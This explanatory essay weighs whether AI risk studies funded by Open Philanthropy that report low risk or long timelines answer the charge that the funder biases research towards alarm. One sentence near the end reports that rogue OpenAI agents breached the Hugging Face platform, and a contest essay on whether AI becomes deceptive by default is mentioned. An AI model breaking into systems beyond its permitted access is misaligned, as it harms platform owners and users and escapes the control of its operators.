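# Low-risk and long-timeline findings in research funded by Open Philanthropy

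## Open Philanthropy, the charge of alarm and what would count against it

Open Philanthropy is the former name of Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker and the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna. Critics have long held that this money biases AI research towards high estimates of risk and early dates for powerful AI (the alarm charge). A common reply is to list studies that Open Philanthropy funded and that put the risk low or the arrival of powerful AI far off. Whether such a list answers the critics depends on which claim they are making, because they make several and a study that refutes one may not refute the others.

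### The funder and its money

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Its staff investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of them. On 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and reported that it had helped the couple give away over $4 billion and that its AI work went back to 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). As part of a plan to serve more donors, it also turned its programme areas into funds that outsiders can pay into. In 2025, donors other than Good Ventures provided over $200 million of a total of over $1 billion, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026).

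Staff first choose a cause by comparing how many individuals each problem affects and how badly, how little other philanthropists spend on it, and how far more money would help. Programme officers then look for the proposals within that cause with the most expected benefit per dollar. They can track lead poisoning by measuring the lead in people's blood, but they have no comparable measure for the chance of a global catastrophe. Coefficient Giving says that it relies there on intermediate goals and qualitative comparisons of proposals. Grantmakers therefore depend on their general picture of how AI will develop for much of what they would learn from data elsewhere. Campos and Schiff make the same observation about all the donors and organisations in this field in their handbook chapter, *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. They write that the indicators these groups use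 to judge a grant derive from their strategic views about which developments are dangerous.

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking explained in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides its main investigator. A $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute went through 12 days after the first conversation.

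The same update gives the latest official spending figures for technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (roughly, bringing people into the field and training them). The organisation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million committed in August alone. Campos and Schiff put its total grants to the field up to 2023 at $330 million. AI is still only part of what it funds. In *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell announced that Coefficient Giving had committed that amount to work on global health and poverty.

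The funder is also open about its opinion. In the September update, the head of grantmaking wrote that transformative AI may come soon, that their own expected date for it had moved closer, and that people who took short timelines seriously were "looking increasingly correct". The dispute is therefore over what effect the organisation's worry about AI has on the research, not over whether it is worried.

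### The charge as critics make it

The best-known version of the charge is an October 2023 Politico report, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It focuses on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows. A year later, the three senators who worked most closely with majority leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently unveiled a plan to license AI developers, had a Horizon fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

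Politico also reported Open Philanthropy's grants to research organisations. RAND, a large policy think tank, received $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million the next month for biosecurity. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had received $97 million in two grants. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the May 2023 statement on the "risk of extinction from AI", had received $5.2 million.

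The critics in the report object mainly to the choice of subject. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of existential danger would distract lawmakers from harms that AI systems already cause, such as bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the catastrophic scenarios "speculative science fiction" and asked how likely they were and what the evidence was. Raji also argued that licences for advanced AI would entrench the few companies able to obtain them. Open Philanthropy had ties to two of those companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president.

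Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied the alleged financial motive and argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies most. He also said that the organisation funds many people in AI policy who do not particularly share its concern about catastrophe. RAND and CSET said that donors have no say in their conclusions. Horizon said that it does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. The record on that point is mixed, because in an August 2022 document Open Philanthropy described suitable candidates as sharing its interest in global catastrophic risks, but added that it did not expect them to hold any particular worldview.

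Politico's report contains no example of a study whose result the money changed. The closest case is that of Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher who circulated a licensing proposal to congressional staff in April 2023, the month of the $5.5 million grant. RAND said the grant had no bearing on its recommendations. The timing fits a donor finding a researcher who already agreed with it at least as well as it fits a researcher who gave in to a donor. A policy proposal is also not a finding about how large the risk is.

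Campos and Schiff give a calmer account of the same influence. They write that Open Philanthropy quickly became the field's main grantmaker, and that its money allowed it "to express its strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels": training for young researchers, fellowships, conferences, academic grants and new organisations. They report the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", which they trace in part to the rationalist community, an internet subculture that formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and they warn that a movement with few donors depends on those donors. But their history also contains evidence against the charge of alarm. The field's pioneers, above all Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that making advanced AI safe was extremely hard and that its abilities would at some point jump. The circle that gained influence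 from 2015, with Karnofsky as its philanthropist, thought the technical problems more tractable and expected gradual progress. Open Philanthropy's money therefore favoured the less pessimistic side compared with the field's founders, but favoured alarm compared with Raji or Venkatasubramanian, so any claim that the funder pushed research in some direction needs to state its starting point.

Since then the charge has shifted from the research to public opinion. In November 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that public distrust of AI is manufactured. Fortune (2025) reported that he relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who attributes more than $1 billion of spending on existential risk from AI to a handful of donors, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest. Sacks and Raji both blame Open Philanthropy, though they want nearly opposite things from government. By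 September 2026 several Trump administration officials were attacking effective altruism, the movement for evidence-based giving with which the funder is closely aligned. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describe these attacks as a way to discredit worry about AI before it leads to legislation.

### Where money could have its effect

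A funder can shape research through the people it pays, the questions they work on, the results they reach and the publicity those results get. Both the critics and the people who reply to them switch between these kinds of influence without distinguishing them.

A low-risk finding directly tests only whether the funder influenced the results. If a researcher takes the funder's money to study how dangerous AI is and publishes the conclusion that the danger is small, the money did not buy that conclusion. The test is stronger if the researcher kept receiving grants afterwards, since a funder that wanted alarm could have punished the result by ending its support.

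A low-risk or long-timeline finding is evidence about how Open Philanthropy chose its grantees only if the funder knew the researcher's views beforehand. A grant to a known sceptic counts against the idea that Open Philanthropy paid only believers, but a surprising result from someone who had seemed worried does not, because the funder may have picked that person for the worry. Selection by the funder can make a body of work lean one way even if every grantee is honest and nobody is pressured.

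A low-risk finding has almost no bearing on criticism of the choice of research questions. Raji complained that the study of human extinction from AI crowds out other subjects. That complaint would stand even if every funded study reached a reassuring conclusion, because a study that puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand is still about extinction.

On publicity, a published low estimate is only partial evidence. It rules out outright suppression, but it doesn't show whether anyone promoted the paper or whether it sat on a website while other grantees briefed senators about extinction. Settling that would require comparing the press coverage, testimony and events devoted to high and low findings.

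Even for results, one case proves little about a tendency. Suppose that disinterested researchers would report a low risk in 40 studies out of 100, and that the donor's money cuts this to 20 in 100. Even with so severe a bias, the probability of at least one low-risk result among 20 independent studies would be 1 − 0.8²⁰, or nearly 99 per cent. We should therefore expect to find such a study whether the charge is true or false. It would count against the charge if low-risk findings were at least as common in all the work the donor funded as in comparable work with other funding. A single case refutes only the claim that the money never pays for reassurance, and none of the critics in Politico's report made that claim.

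### Four things that pass for counterexamples

The cases that defenders cite are also of different kinds, and only some of them are about risk at all.

Some of these findings are low estimates of the probability of catastrophe, usually existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A world in which people survive under a permanent tyranny would qualify, so a person's estimate for extinction alone should be lower than their estimate for existential catastrophe. An estimate of one per cent is low compared with what the field's founders feared, but very high compared with the risk that regulators accept from a power station. Several of the best-known low figures come from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions, who took part in a 2022 tournament on existential risks.

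Other findings are long timelines. A timeline is a forecast of when AI of some defined level of ability will exist. Open Philanthropy has mostly forecast transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. A late date counts against the charge's claim that such AI is near, but not against its claim that the AI is dangerous. One person may expect transformative AI in 2070 and think it will probably end in disaster, while another may expect it in three years and look forward to it. Long timelines do often make people calmer, because they leave more time to prepare, but the conclusion that there is less danger needs its own argument. The date when a forecast was made matters too, since thirty years ahead was an unremarkable guess at one time and a contrarian one later.

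A finding of slower progress is a measurement or a projection from one. Researchers may find that the computing power behind new models is growing more slowly than before, or that suitable training data will run short. Epoch AI, a research group funded by Open Philanthropy, does much work of this sort. Growth can slow and still be fast, and one input can grow more slowly while another speeds up. Someone can therefore accept such a finding and still consistently hold a short timeline and a high estimate of risk.

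CSET's spokeswoman told Politico that some of its researchers emphasise the harms of existing AI in addition to long-term risks, and Coefficient Giving pays for malaria prevention on a large scale. The more research there is on present-day harms, the weaker the complaint about which questions get funded. But that research cannot show that the donor's research on catastrophe is unbiased, because it covers a different subject, and the malaria grants are not evidence on either point.

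### How a study can be tied to the funder

Open Philanthropy's funding arrangements gave it very different amounts of power over research results. The more power it had, the more a low-risk finding counts against the charge that it uses that power to produce alarm.

Open Philanthropy had the most influence over its own employees, since an employer chooses the topic, reads the drafts, and decides on publication and promotion. In-house research that is less alarming than critics would predict is therefore good evidence that the organisation did not require its staff to reach alarming conclusions. It is poor evidence of independence, though, because the staff's opinions guide the grants. A low estimate from inside may have been the organisation's own view, and if so, it could have discouraged higher estimates outside.

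Under a contract, the funder sets a question and pays an outsider to answer it. The funder may see the work before the public does, and it can hire someone else next time. A project grant gives the funder less control. The researcher usually proposes the work and receives the money before producing a result, so the funder's influence comes mostly from the prospect of another grant. In both cases the funder has approved the question, so a reassuring answer shows at least that it was willing to pay for research that could produce an uncomfortable answer.

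General support funds an organisation rather than a particular study. The donor may never have heard of a paper that somebody later attributes to its funding, so a low-risk finding in that paper is weak evidence of what the donor wanted. RAND's two grants in 2023, for instance, were for broad subjects, and its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had discretion over how to spend them. But general support can also make an organisation most dependent on its donor. Politico described CSET as almost entirely funded by Open Philanthropy, and an organisation in that position has reason to think about renewal even if nobody mentions it. Renewals can be large, and Coefficient Giving reports that Epoch AI's latest is $68 million over three years, more than double its support over the previous four years.

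Unlike a grant, a prize is paid after the work is finished. If the author didn't know about the prize while writing, the money cannot have influenced the conclusion, and the award is evidence only of what the funder was willing to honour and publicise. If the funder announced the contest first, entrants had a reason to guess what the judges would like. A prize for a low-risk essay is then evidence against the charge of alarm, and for the same reason, someone who suspects the funder of favouring reassurance would look for it.

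## The view that low-risk findings answer the charge

Defenders of Open Philanthropy argue that if its money had biased results towards its own beliefs, as the alarm charge holds, funded studies would rarely have reported less danger, or slower progress, than it expected. The few that did would have gone unpublished, or their researchers would have lost out on the next grant. But researchers did publish such studies, and Open Philanthropy gave some of them prizes and further money. The defenders conclude that the bias is either absent or too weak to matter.

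The clearest statement of the argument comes from a LessWrong discussion of nearly the reverse accusation. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) accused the funder of having promoted timelines that were too long and estimates of ruin that were too low, and asked insiders to correct him. Commenters debated whether grantees tell a grantmaker what it wants to hear, and whether superforecasters had done so in the 2022 tournament on existential risks. One commenter argued that the superforecasters had not. In 2020, a report by Open Philanthropy's own staff had projected that a single training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. Two years later, the superforecasters expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million and the largest of 2050 to cost only $300 million. If they had been leaning towards the funder's opinions, the commenter wrote, "they should have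 been way more bullish", that is, expected much faster progress. A funder that picked forecasters for agreeing with it would also have ended up with more bullish ones. The commenter thought it simpler to suppose that the wider world, including superforecasters, had badly underestimated AI progress.

The same commenter cited a second set of forecasts that had turned out far too low. Jacob Steinhardt, who advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions, had commissioned them, and the commenter believed he had done so without the funder's money. In fact, as a reply pointed out, Open Philanthropy had paid for them, probably through a direct payment to the forecasting company Hypermind. That would explain why a search of the grants list for Steinhardt's name had found nothing. This helps the defence slightly, since it adds another funded result that contradicted the funder's expectations. Forecasters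 who specialised in AI, whom Steinhardt had consulted as a check, were also surprised by the pace of progress, so an honest, widely shared mistake explains the low numbers at least as well as pressure does.

Other defenders rely more on the staff's character. Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to Yudkowsky on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the disputed reports as "earnest attempts" by staff to work out what was true and let others engage with their reasoning. He granted that their employment at a big funder was a confounder, but called it a "second order" one. Yudkowsky agreed that they were earnest, but he thought it was hard to keep one's beliefs from being influenced by what pleases funders and friends, and that the staff had not known this. Both men accept the staff's sincerity and still disagree about the bias, so sincerity can't settle the matter. The argument from unwelcome results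 avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity.

Outside observers have made related arguments about worry over AI in general. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, grants that well-funded groups deserve scepticism but disputes that their funding shows their concerns to be baseless. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Alexander is responding to the claim that AI companies stoke fear for profit, so the survey doesn't answer the charge against a philanthropic donor. But he compares people who have the suspect tie with people who don't, and the defence of Open Philanthropy needs the same kind of comparison.

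### How much one study should move a reader

Suppose that 10 per cent of studies find low risk if the process is biased, and 50 per cent do if it is unbiased. If one study drawn at random from everything the funder paid for finds low risk, that result is five times as likely without bias as with it (0.5 ÷ 0.1). Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, multiplies the odds against bias by five. A reader who began at even odds ends at five to one against bias, or an 83 per cent probability that there is none. A critic who began at four to one in favour of bias ends at five to four against it, a large shift for one study.

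High-risk studies are evidence too. The biased process produces them nine times in ten and the unbiased one five times in ten, so each high-risk study drawn at random multiplies the odds in favour of bias by 1.8. Three of them multiply the odds by 5.8, which more than cancels the effect of the one low-risk study.

The bigger problem is that nobody in this dispute picks studies at random. Defenders look for low-risk studies, and among 20 studies they will probably find one even if the bias is severe. At the rates assumed here, finding one multiplies the odds against bias by only 1.14, so a reader who began at even odds should now put the probability of no bias at 53 per cent.

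A longer list is better evidence, but its worth depends on how many studies the defender had to choose from. With the same assumed rates, this is what follows from learning that a funder's output contains at least five low-risk studies:

| Studies funded in all | Chance of five or more if biased | Chance of five or more if unbiased | Odds against bias multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 99% | 23 |
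| 50 | 57% | nearly 100% | 1.8 |
| 100 | 98% | nearly 100% | 1.02 |

The same five studies are nearly decisive in the table's first row but have almost no value as evidence in its last. The table treats the studies as independent, but five reports that draw on the same forecasters, or repeat one method in successive years, should count as fewer than five.

One in ten against one in two is also a very severe bias, and I know of no reason to assume one so large.

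Drug research provides an example of real funding bias. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a review of 75 methodological studies that found favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often in industry-funded work as in other work. If half of the independent studies were favourable, 33 per cent of the industry-funded studies would be unfavourable, compared with 50 per cent of the others. Learning that a randomly chosen study was unfavourable would then multiply the odds against bias by about 1.5.

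Two narrower counts give similar factors. In *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, 85 per cent of industry-funded trials had a positive main result, against 67 per cent of the rest. Unwelcome results were therefore 2.2 times as common in the other trials (33 per cent against 15 per cent). *How Can the Evidence from Global Large-scale Clinical Trials for Cardiovascular Diseases* reports positive results in 30 of 55 industry-funded trials and 7 of 28 others, a factor of about 1.7. The parallel with a philanthropic donor is loose, because a drug company has a product to sell and can choose its most promising drugs to test. But these figures show that industry-funded research can clearly favour its sponsors and still produce many results unwelcome to them. A handful of low-risk findings is compatible with a bias of that size.

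### Prizes and renewed grants

The second argument is about what happened after the unwelcome results came out. Open Philanthropy's *managing funder grantee dynamics responsibly*, a published version of its internal advice to programme officers, says that staff want critics "to feel rewarded rather than punished for speaking up" and try to make some tangible change in response to criticism. A reader suggested also paying a small prize to the grantees who had most changed the funder's mind. The staff replied that such rewards could take a fair amount of work to get right.

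In September 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament, because it considered the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview" (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). It had already awarded the institute $6.3 million in grants. The contest drew 135 entries on the timing and dangers of transformative AI, and Open Philanthropy paid the winners $225,000 in all. The six winning essays leaned towards lower risk or longer timelines. One argued that investors in financial markets were not expecting transformative AI within 30 years, and another that AI systems are less than 1 per cent likely to become deceptive by default. Defenders of Open Philanthropy can also cite Epoch AI, whose funding grew after it published findings of slower progress.

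The prizes rule out a crude version of the charge, in which the funder buries or punishes anything reassuring. They are weaker evidence about how its funding affects research in general. The contest asked for challenges to the funder's views, so the judges were looking for disagreement, and the winners are not a sample of the research it funds. Schukraft also wrote that the judges sometimes liked an entry because it argued crisply for a conclusion they rejected. A commenter on LessWrong believed that Open Philanthropy would not have run the contest if the cryptocurrency company FTX had not started one and then collapsed.

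The tournament ended in October 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended the $6.3 million for the Forecasting Research Institute that December, and the institute published its write-up in 2023. If the grantmakers had already seen the forecasts, they funded the institute in spite of them. Otherwise, the $6.3 million isn't evidence of how they respond to unwelcome findings. The $75,000 award is clearer evidence, because it came after publication and Schukraft gave the results as the reason for it.

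A funder may also renew a group's grant because it values the group's methods, data or reliability, even if it dislikes one of the group's reports. Suppose an unbiased funder renews eight in ten competent groups after an unwelcome result, and a funder that punishes such results renews six in ten. Each renewal then multiplies the odds that the funder is unbiased by only 1.33, and it would take six independent renewals to outweigh a factor of five. Epoch AI's case is even harder to interpret, because it has published a great deal and no single finding explains its funding.

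Outsiders also cannot easily count the groups that lost support. *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024), written by an Open Philanthropy employee, says that the organisation turns down the vast majority of the opportunities it sees, for many different reasons. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that a group was punished. A list of renewals without a matching list of refusals is also poor evidence that no group was.

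A sufficiently suspicious critic can say that the funder pays sceptics to look open-minded, and would have said that it was silencing them if it had stopped paying. Defenders can fairly reply that if the charge fits both outcomes, neither is evidence for it. The public award in September 2023 also gave later grantees a prominent example of the funder paying for disagreement. Researchers who fear for their funding act on what they think the funder will do, so fear of punishment is a less plausible explanation for alarming results published since then than for earlier ones.

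### Grant officers who withheld their opinions

The third argument is about pressure on grantees that a list of grants would not show. In the discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group with Open Philanthropy funding, described asking one of the funder's staff what they believed on some question. The staff member declined to answer, so that grantees would not fit their own views too closely to the funder's. The researcher found this frustrating and protested that the group was very opinionated and would not adopt the funder's beliefs without questioning them.

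If staff did this routinely, it would remove one way for a funder's opinion to reach its grantees. An organisation that wanted to hear its own views repeated would also have little reason to do it. But this is one person's memory of one conversation, and the protest about being opinionated is weak evidence, because people who conform without noticing would say the same. The researcher conceded that grantees may have conformed anyway, and thought that some communities deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy, though more for its reputation as a group of good thinkers than for its money. If so, the funder still influenced those communities, though not mainly through its grants, and its reputation among researchers is hard to separate from its power to pay them.

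People at Open Philanthropy have openly acknowledged the problem. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Holden Karnofsky repeated the saying that a philanthropist never again tells a bad joke, because everyone laughs to stay on the philanthropist's good side. In its advice to programme officers, Open Philanthropy admitted that it gets little pushback by default, and that grantees occasionally respond to a casual suggestion with a major proposal to carry it out, even when they have good reason to think it a bad idea.

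The same advice is evidence against reading the Berkeley conversation as a general policy. It recommends that officers be open with existing grantees about what the funder does and doesn't like, and make clear when a remark is only a passing thought. It also recommends withholding some things, mainly signs of how interested officers are in funding a project, so that applicants don't waste work on proposals that may fail.

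Yudkowsky remembers being told more than the Berkeley researcher was. He says Open Philanthropy staff told him in person that two of their colleagues' reports, one on timelines and one on the risk from AI, represented the organisation's view, and that his institute should address those premises if it wanted money. His memory is no better as evidence than the researcher's, and the two accounts may describe different officers at different times. But both reports were public, so a grantee could learn the funder's view from them even if an officer declined to give it in a meeting. A stronger test would compare grantees' forecasts from before their first grant with their forecasts some years later, alongside those of similar researchers whom Open Philanthropy never funded.

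## The view that low-risk findings leave the charge standing

A critic can accept that Open Philanthropy paid for low-risk findings, let researchers publish them and kept funding the same people, and still maintain the alarm charge. Critics have seldom discussed those findings directly, so their reply has to be inferred mostly from their writing on similar cases. The bluntest version concerns another donor. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* examines SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies. SaferAI's main funder, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, also led an early investment round in Anthropic. The essay concludes that "the arrangement is the problem, not the output", although SaferAI had issued three downgrades, which suggests that its ratings are not simply friendly.

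Low-risk findings might not weaken the charge against Open Philanthropy, either because the donor's influence lies in the questions it pays researchers to study, or because low estimates of risk support the same programme as high ones. Paying for dissent might also earn trust for the donor without changing where most of its money goes.

### The choice of question

On its web page about AI risk, Open Philanthropy said it was looking for work that might make accidents less likely or "help society prepare for major advances". An applicant who responds has already accepted that accidents are a danger and that society should prepare for major advances.

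*Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) attacks this choice of question with a satire. A country ignores the engineers who study drones hitting passenger jets and instead pays new graduates vast sums to think about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people. If one of the graduates found that the dogs will probably never grow thumbs, the finding might well be correct, but nobody would have learned anything about passenger jets from it.

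The best real example is a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that Open Philanthropy has partly funded. It invited about 20,000 AI researchers, and 2,778 took part. Half put the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5 per cent or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer them. For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build machines able to outperform humans at every task. Dietterich argued that almost any result from those questions could support alarming conclusions. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't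 specify how it would come about.

Other critics look beyond the research to policy. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Black discrimination, argues that AI safety's idea of catastrophe leaves out discrimination and has shaped the safety frameworks AI companies publish. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) cite $336 million from Open Philanthropy as a sign of where resources go. They complain that the debate is now about how to align superintelligence with human values, when people should be asking which AI systems they want and who should develop them. Campos and Schiff add that the field framed AI risk early on as a technical problem, which left the public little to contribute.

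Cost also favours technical work. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a computational paper can cost under $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. The paper's examples of grants that favour technical work come from OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, so this preference is not unique to Open Philanthropy.

One reply to Dietterich is that asking a question does not determine the answer. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey could answer zero, and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 0.38 per cent for extinction, about a thirteenth of the survey's figure. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, told Scientific American that at least one survey should ask researchers about existential risk, though not to the exclusion of everything else. Dietterich's objection does hold for the questions that assume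 the machines will exist, since a researcher who thinks nobody will ever build them can't say so when answering them.

Greenwood's satire also assumes what is in dispute, because few aviation engineers would give the dogs a 5 per cent chance. And some of the funder's grantees study past events. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, investigated the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by rogue OpenAI agents.

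The stronger complaint is that research on catastrophe crowds out other work. This is true only if the money or attention would otherwise have gone to that work. Without the AI grants, Moskovitz and Tuna might have spent the money on malaria rather than on audits for discrimination. The evidence on attention is mixed. In *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, says that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss. But Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. People can have both worries, and neither source shows what they would have worried about without the grants. A better test would compare universities that took Open Philanthropy's AI money with similar ones that did not. If research on discrimination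 and privacy grew as fast at both, that would be evidence against crowding out.

Even if the complaint passed that test, a critic who relied on it alone would have given up the claim that the funding leads researchers to report higher risk.

### What a small probability can justify

The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent. Multiplying that by the about 8.2 billion people alive today gives roughly 31 million expected deaths. This figure is an average over a 99.62 per cent chance that nobody dies in this way and a 0.38 per cent chance that everybody does.

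In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) credits the movement with saving about 340,000 lives through GiveWell's charities. If the superforecasters' estimate is right, removing one hundredth of the risk would avert about 312,000 expected deaths, nearly as many. A fundraiser for AI safety could therefore use the same estimate that defenders of Open Philanthropy cite as reassuring.

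People already treat estimates of a few per cent as reasons to act. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5 per cent and presented this as a cause for concern. The median in Grace's survey was also 5 per cent, and she said the worries in it add up to "an emphasis to be careful about these things". Adelstein, arguing that the risks are very serious, told Roytburg that even AI developers see "a few-percent chance" of extinction.

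Loi and colleagues go further, arguing that if someone multiplies even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by a virtually infinite number of future people, the product outweighs anything that affects only the present. A funder that reasoned this way would lose nothing by publishing an estimate of 0.38 per cent. Defenders of Open Philanthropy count low estimates as unwelcome results that the funder tolerated, but tolerating them proves very little if the funder had no reason to object to them.

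But a donor also has to ask what the money buys, and then the size of the estimate matters a great deal. Suppose that $1 billion removes some share of the risk. The cost of averting one expected death is then:

| Share of the risk removed | Cost if the risk is 5% | Cost if the risk is 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $240 | $3,200 |
| 0.1% | $2,400 | $32,000 |
| 0.01% | $24,000 | $320,000 |

The table treats both figures as the chance that everyone now alive dies. That overstates the 5 per cent, since the survey's question also covered a permanent loss of power that people might survive. A donor who will pay up to $5,000 to avert a death would fund the programme at either estimate if it removed 1 per cent of the risk, but only at the higher estimate if it removed 0.1 per cent. So a low-risk finding can change the decision, unless the donor also counts so many people in future generations that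 every entry in the table looks cheap.

Readers can reject that last step, or expected-value reasoning altogether. Loi and colleagues reject it because probabilities for unprecedented events are personal judgments, unlike the observed frequencies of coin flips, and because they don't think expected benefits elsewhere can outweigh violations of basic rights. Thorstad, a philosopher and frequent critic of effective altruism, says that some of his academic readers don't accept expected value theory either. The superforecasters supplied a probability, and the policy comes from people who use it in an expected-value calculation. A reader who rejects that calculation may find 0.38 per cent reassuring.

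The calculation also weakens the alarm charge. If a risk of less than half of one per cent is enough to justify the programme, the funder has little need for research that reports a higher one. It might still want a higher figure to persuade voters and legislators, most of whom do not decide by expected value. That would be a motive for exaggeration, but not evidence that any occurred.

### Dissent as a source of credibility

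In 2023 Open Philanthropy paid $225,000 to the winners of its contest for essays that might change its mind about AI. The Redwood grant alone is 160 times as large. The funder's yearly spending on AI safety is also on course to grow about sixfold from 2024 to 2026. A critic can conclude that the prizes bought a reputation for open-mindedness cheaply, while most of the money went where it would have gone anyway.

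Several observers of the field have made parts of this argument. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues list prize competitions among the practices that sustain the AI safety community, along with forecasting, research and online forums. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that they also found the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. A funder in such a community benefits from being known to reward its critics. Thorstad recalls that Open Philanthropy used to commission academic reviews of its better-known reports, that not all the reviews were enthusiastic, and that they did not always lead to action.

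When Open Philanthropy announced the essay contest, Thorstad had also asked for judges from outside the organization, arguing that a broader panel would give the contest broader credibility. Schukraft replied that the staff had considered this but decided against it, because they wanted entries that would update their own thinking and an outsider would find it harder to represent their point of view. He also called groupthink "a somewhat underappreciated worry" within effective altruism. Using staff as judges makes sense for a contest meant to change the staff's minds, but it makes the prizes poor evidence of how the funder's views would hold up before judges who don't share them.

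One journal editor applied the same reasoning when rejecting a paper in which Thorstad criticised arguments about power-seeking AI. The editor worried that even a critical takedown "could lend legitimacy" to the appearance that those arguments were science. If other editors think likewise, sceptical work will appear mostly where the field's own donors pay for it, and those donors will look more tolerant of dissent than academic journals do, which is awkward for critics of the funder.

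The growth in spending is also ambiguous. A funder would have spent more on AI after 2023 if it had ignored its critics, but also if it had listened to them and then seen AI advance faster than the superforecasters had expected.

A deeper objection is that any result can be made to fit the argument. In an example from journalism, the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* examines the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays the salaries of reporters in major newsrooms and names Open Philanthropy as its largest donor. The article acknowledges that some of these reporters wrote about positive uses of AI, but discounts those stories because the same reporters often wrote negative ones and because negative headlines attract more readers. It doesn't say what mix of stories would have cleared the fellowship.

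*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleges that a group including research nonprofits coordinated to win support for a government slowdown. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) attacks the same movement for being too close to AI companies. A critic could explain a study that finds low risk as cover for the effort Wang alleges, or as a favour to the companies in Williams's account. If critics can choose the motive after seeing the result, the study can't count as evidence against either charge.

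The philosopher Richard Y Chappell objects to this habit in the comments on *Billionaire philanthropy* (Jacobine, 2024), a post that links to one of Thorstad's essays on donors. Chappell wants critics to argue the issue itself before they accuse anyone of bias. He writes that a norm of pointing to vague conflicts of interest "would make intellectual progress impossible", and he shows how easily someone could use it against Thorstad, a humanities professor with left-wing colleagues. A commenter named Jason replies that the relevance of a conflict of interest depends on how much outsiders can see. Nobody needs to know a chess player's motives, because anyone can evaluate the moves. A politician may vote on classified information, so a conflict of interest is fair evidence there. Jason puts billionaire philanthropists somewhere in between.

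That distinction fits Open Philanthropy well if one applies it separately to the research and the grants. Readers can check a published forecast or report themselves, and should do so before asking who paid for it. Suspicion based on the funder's interests is more reasonable for grant decisions, because readers can't check why staff funded one applicant and refused another.

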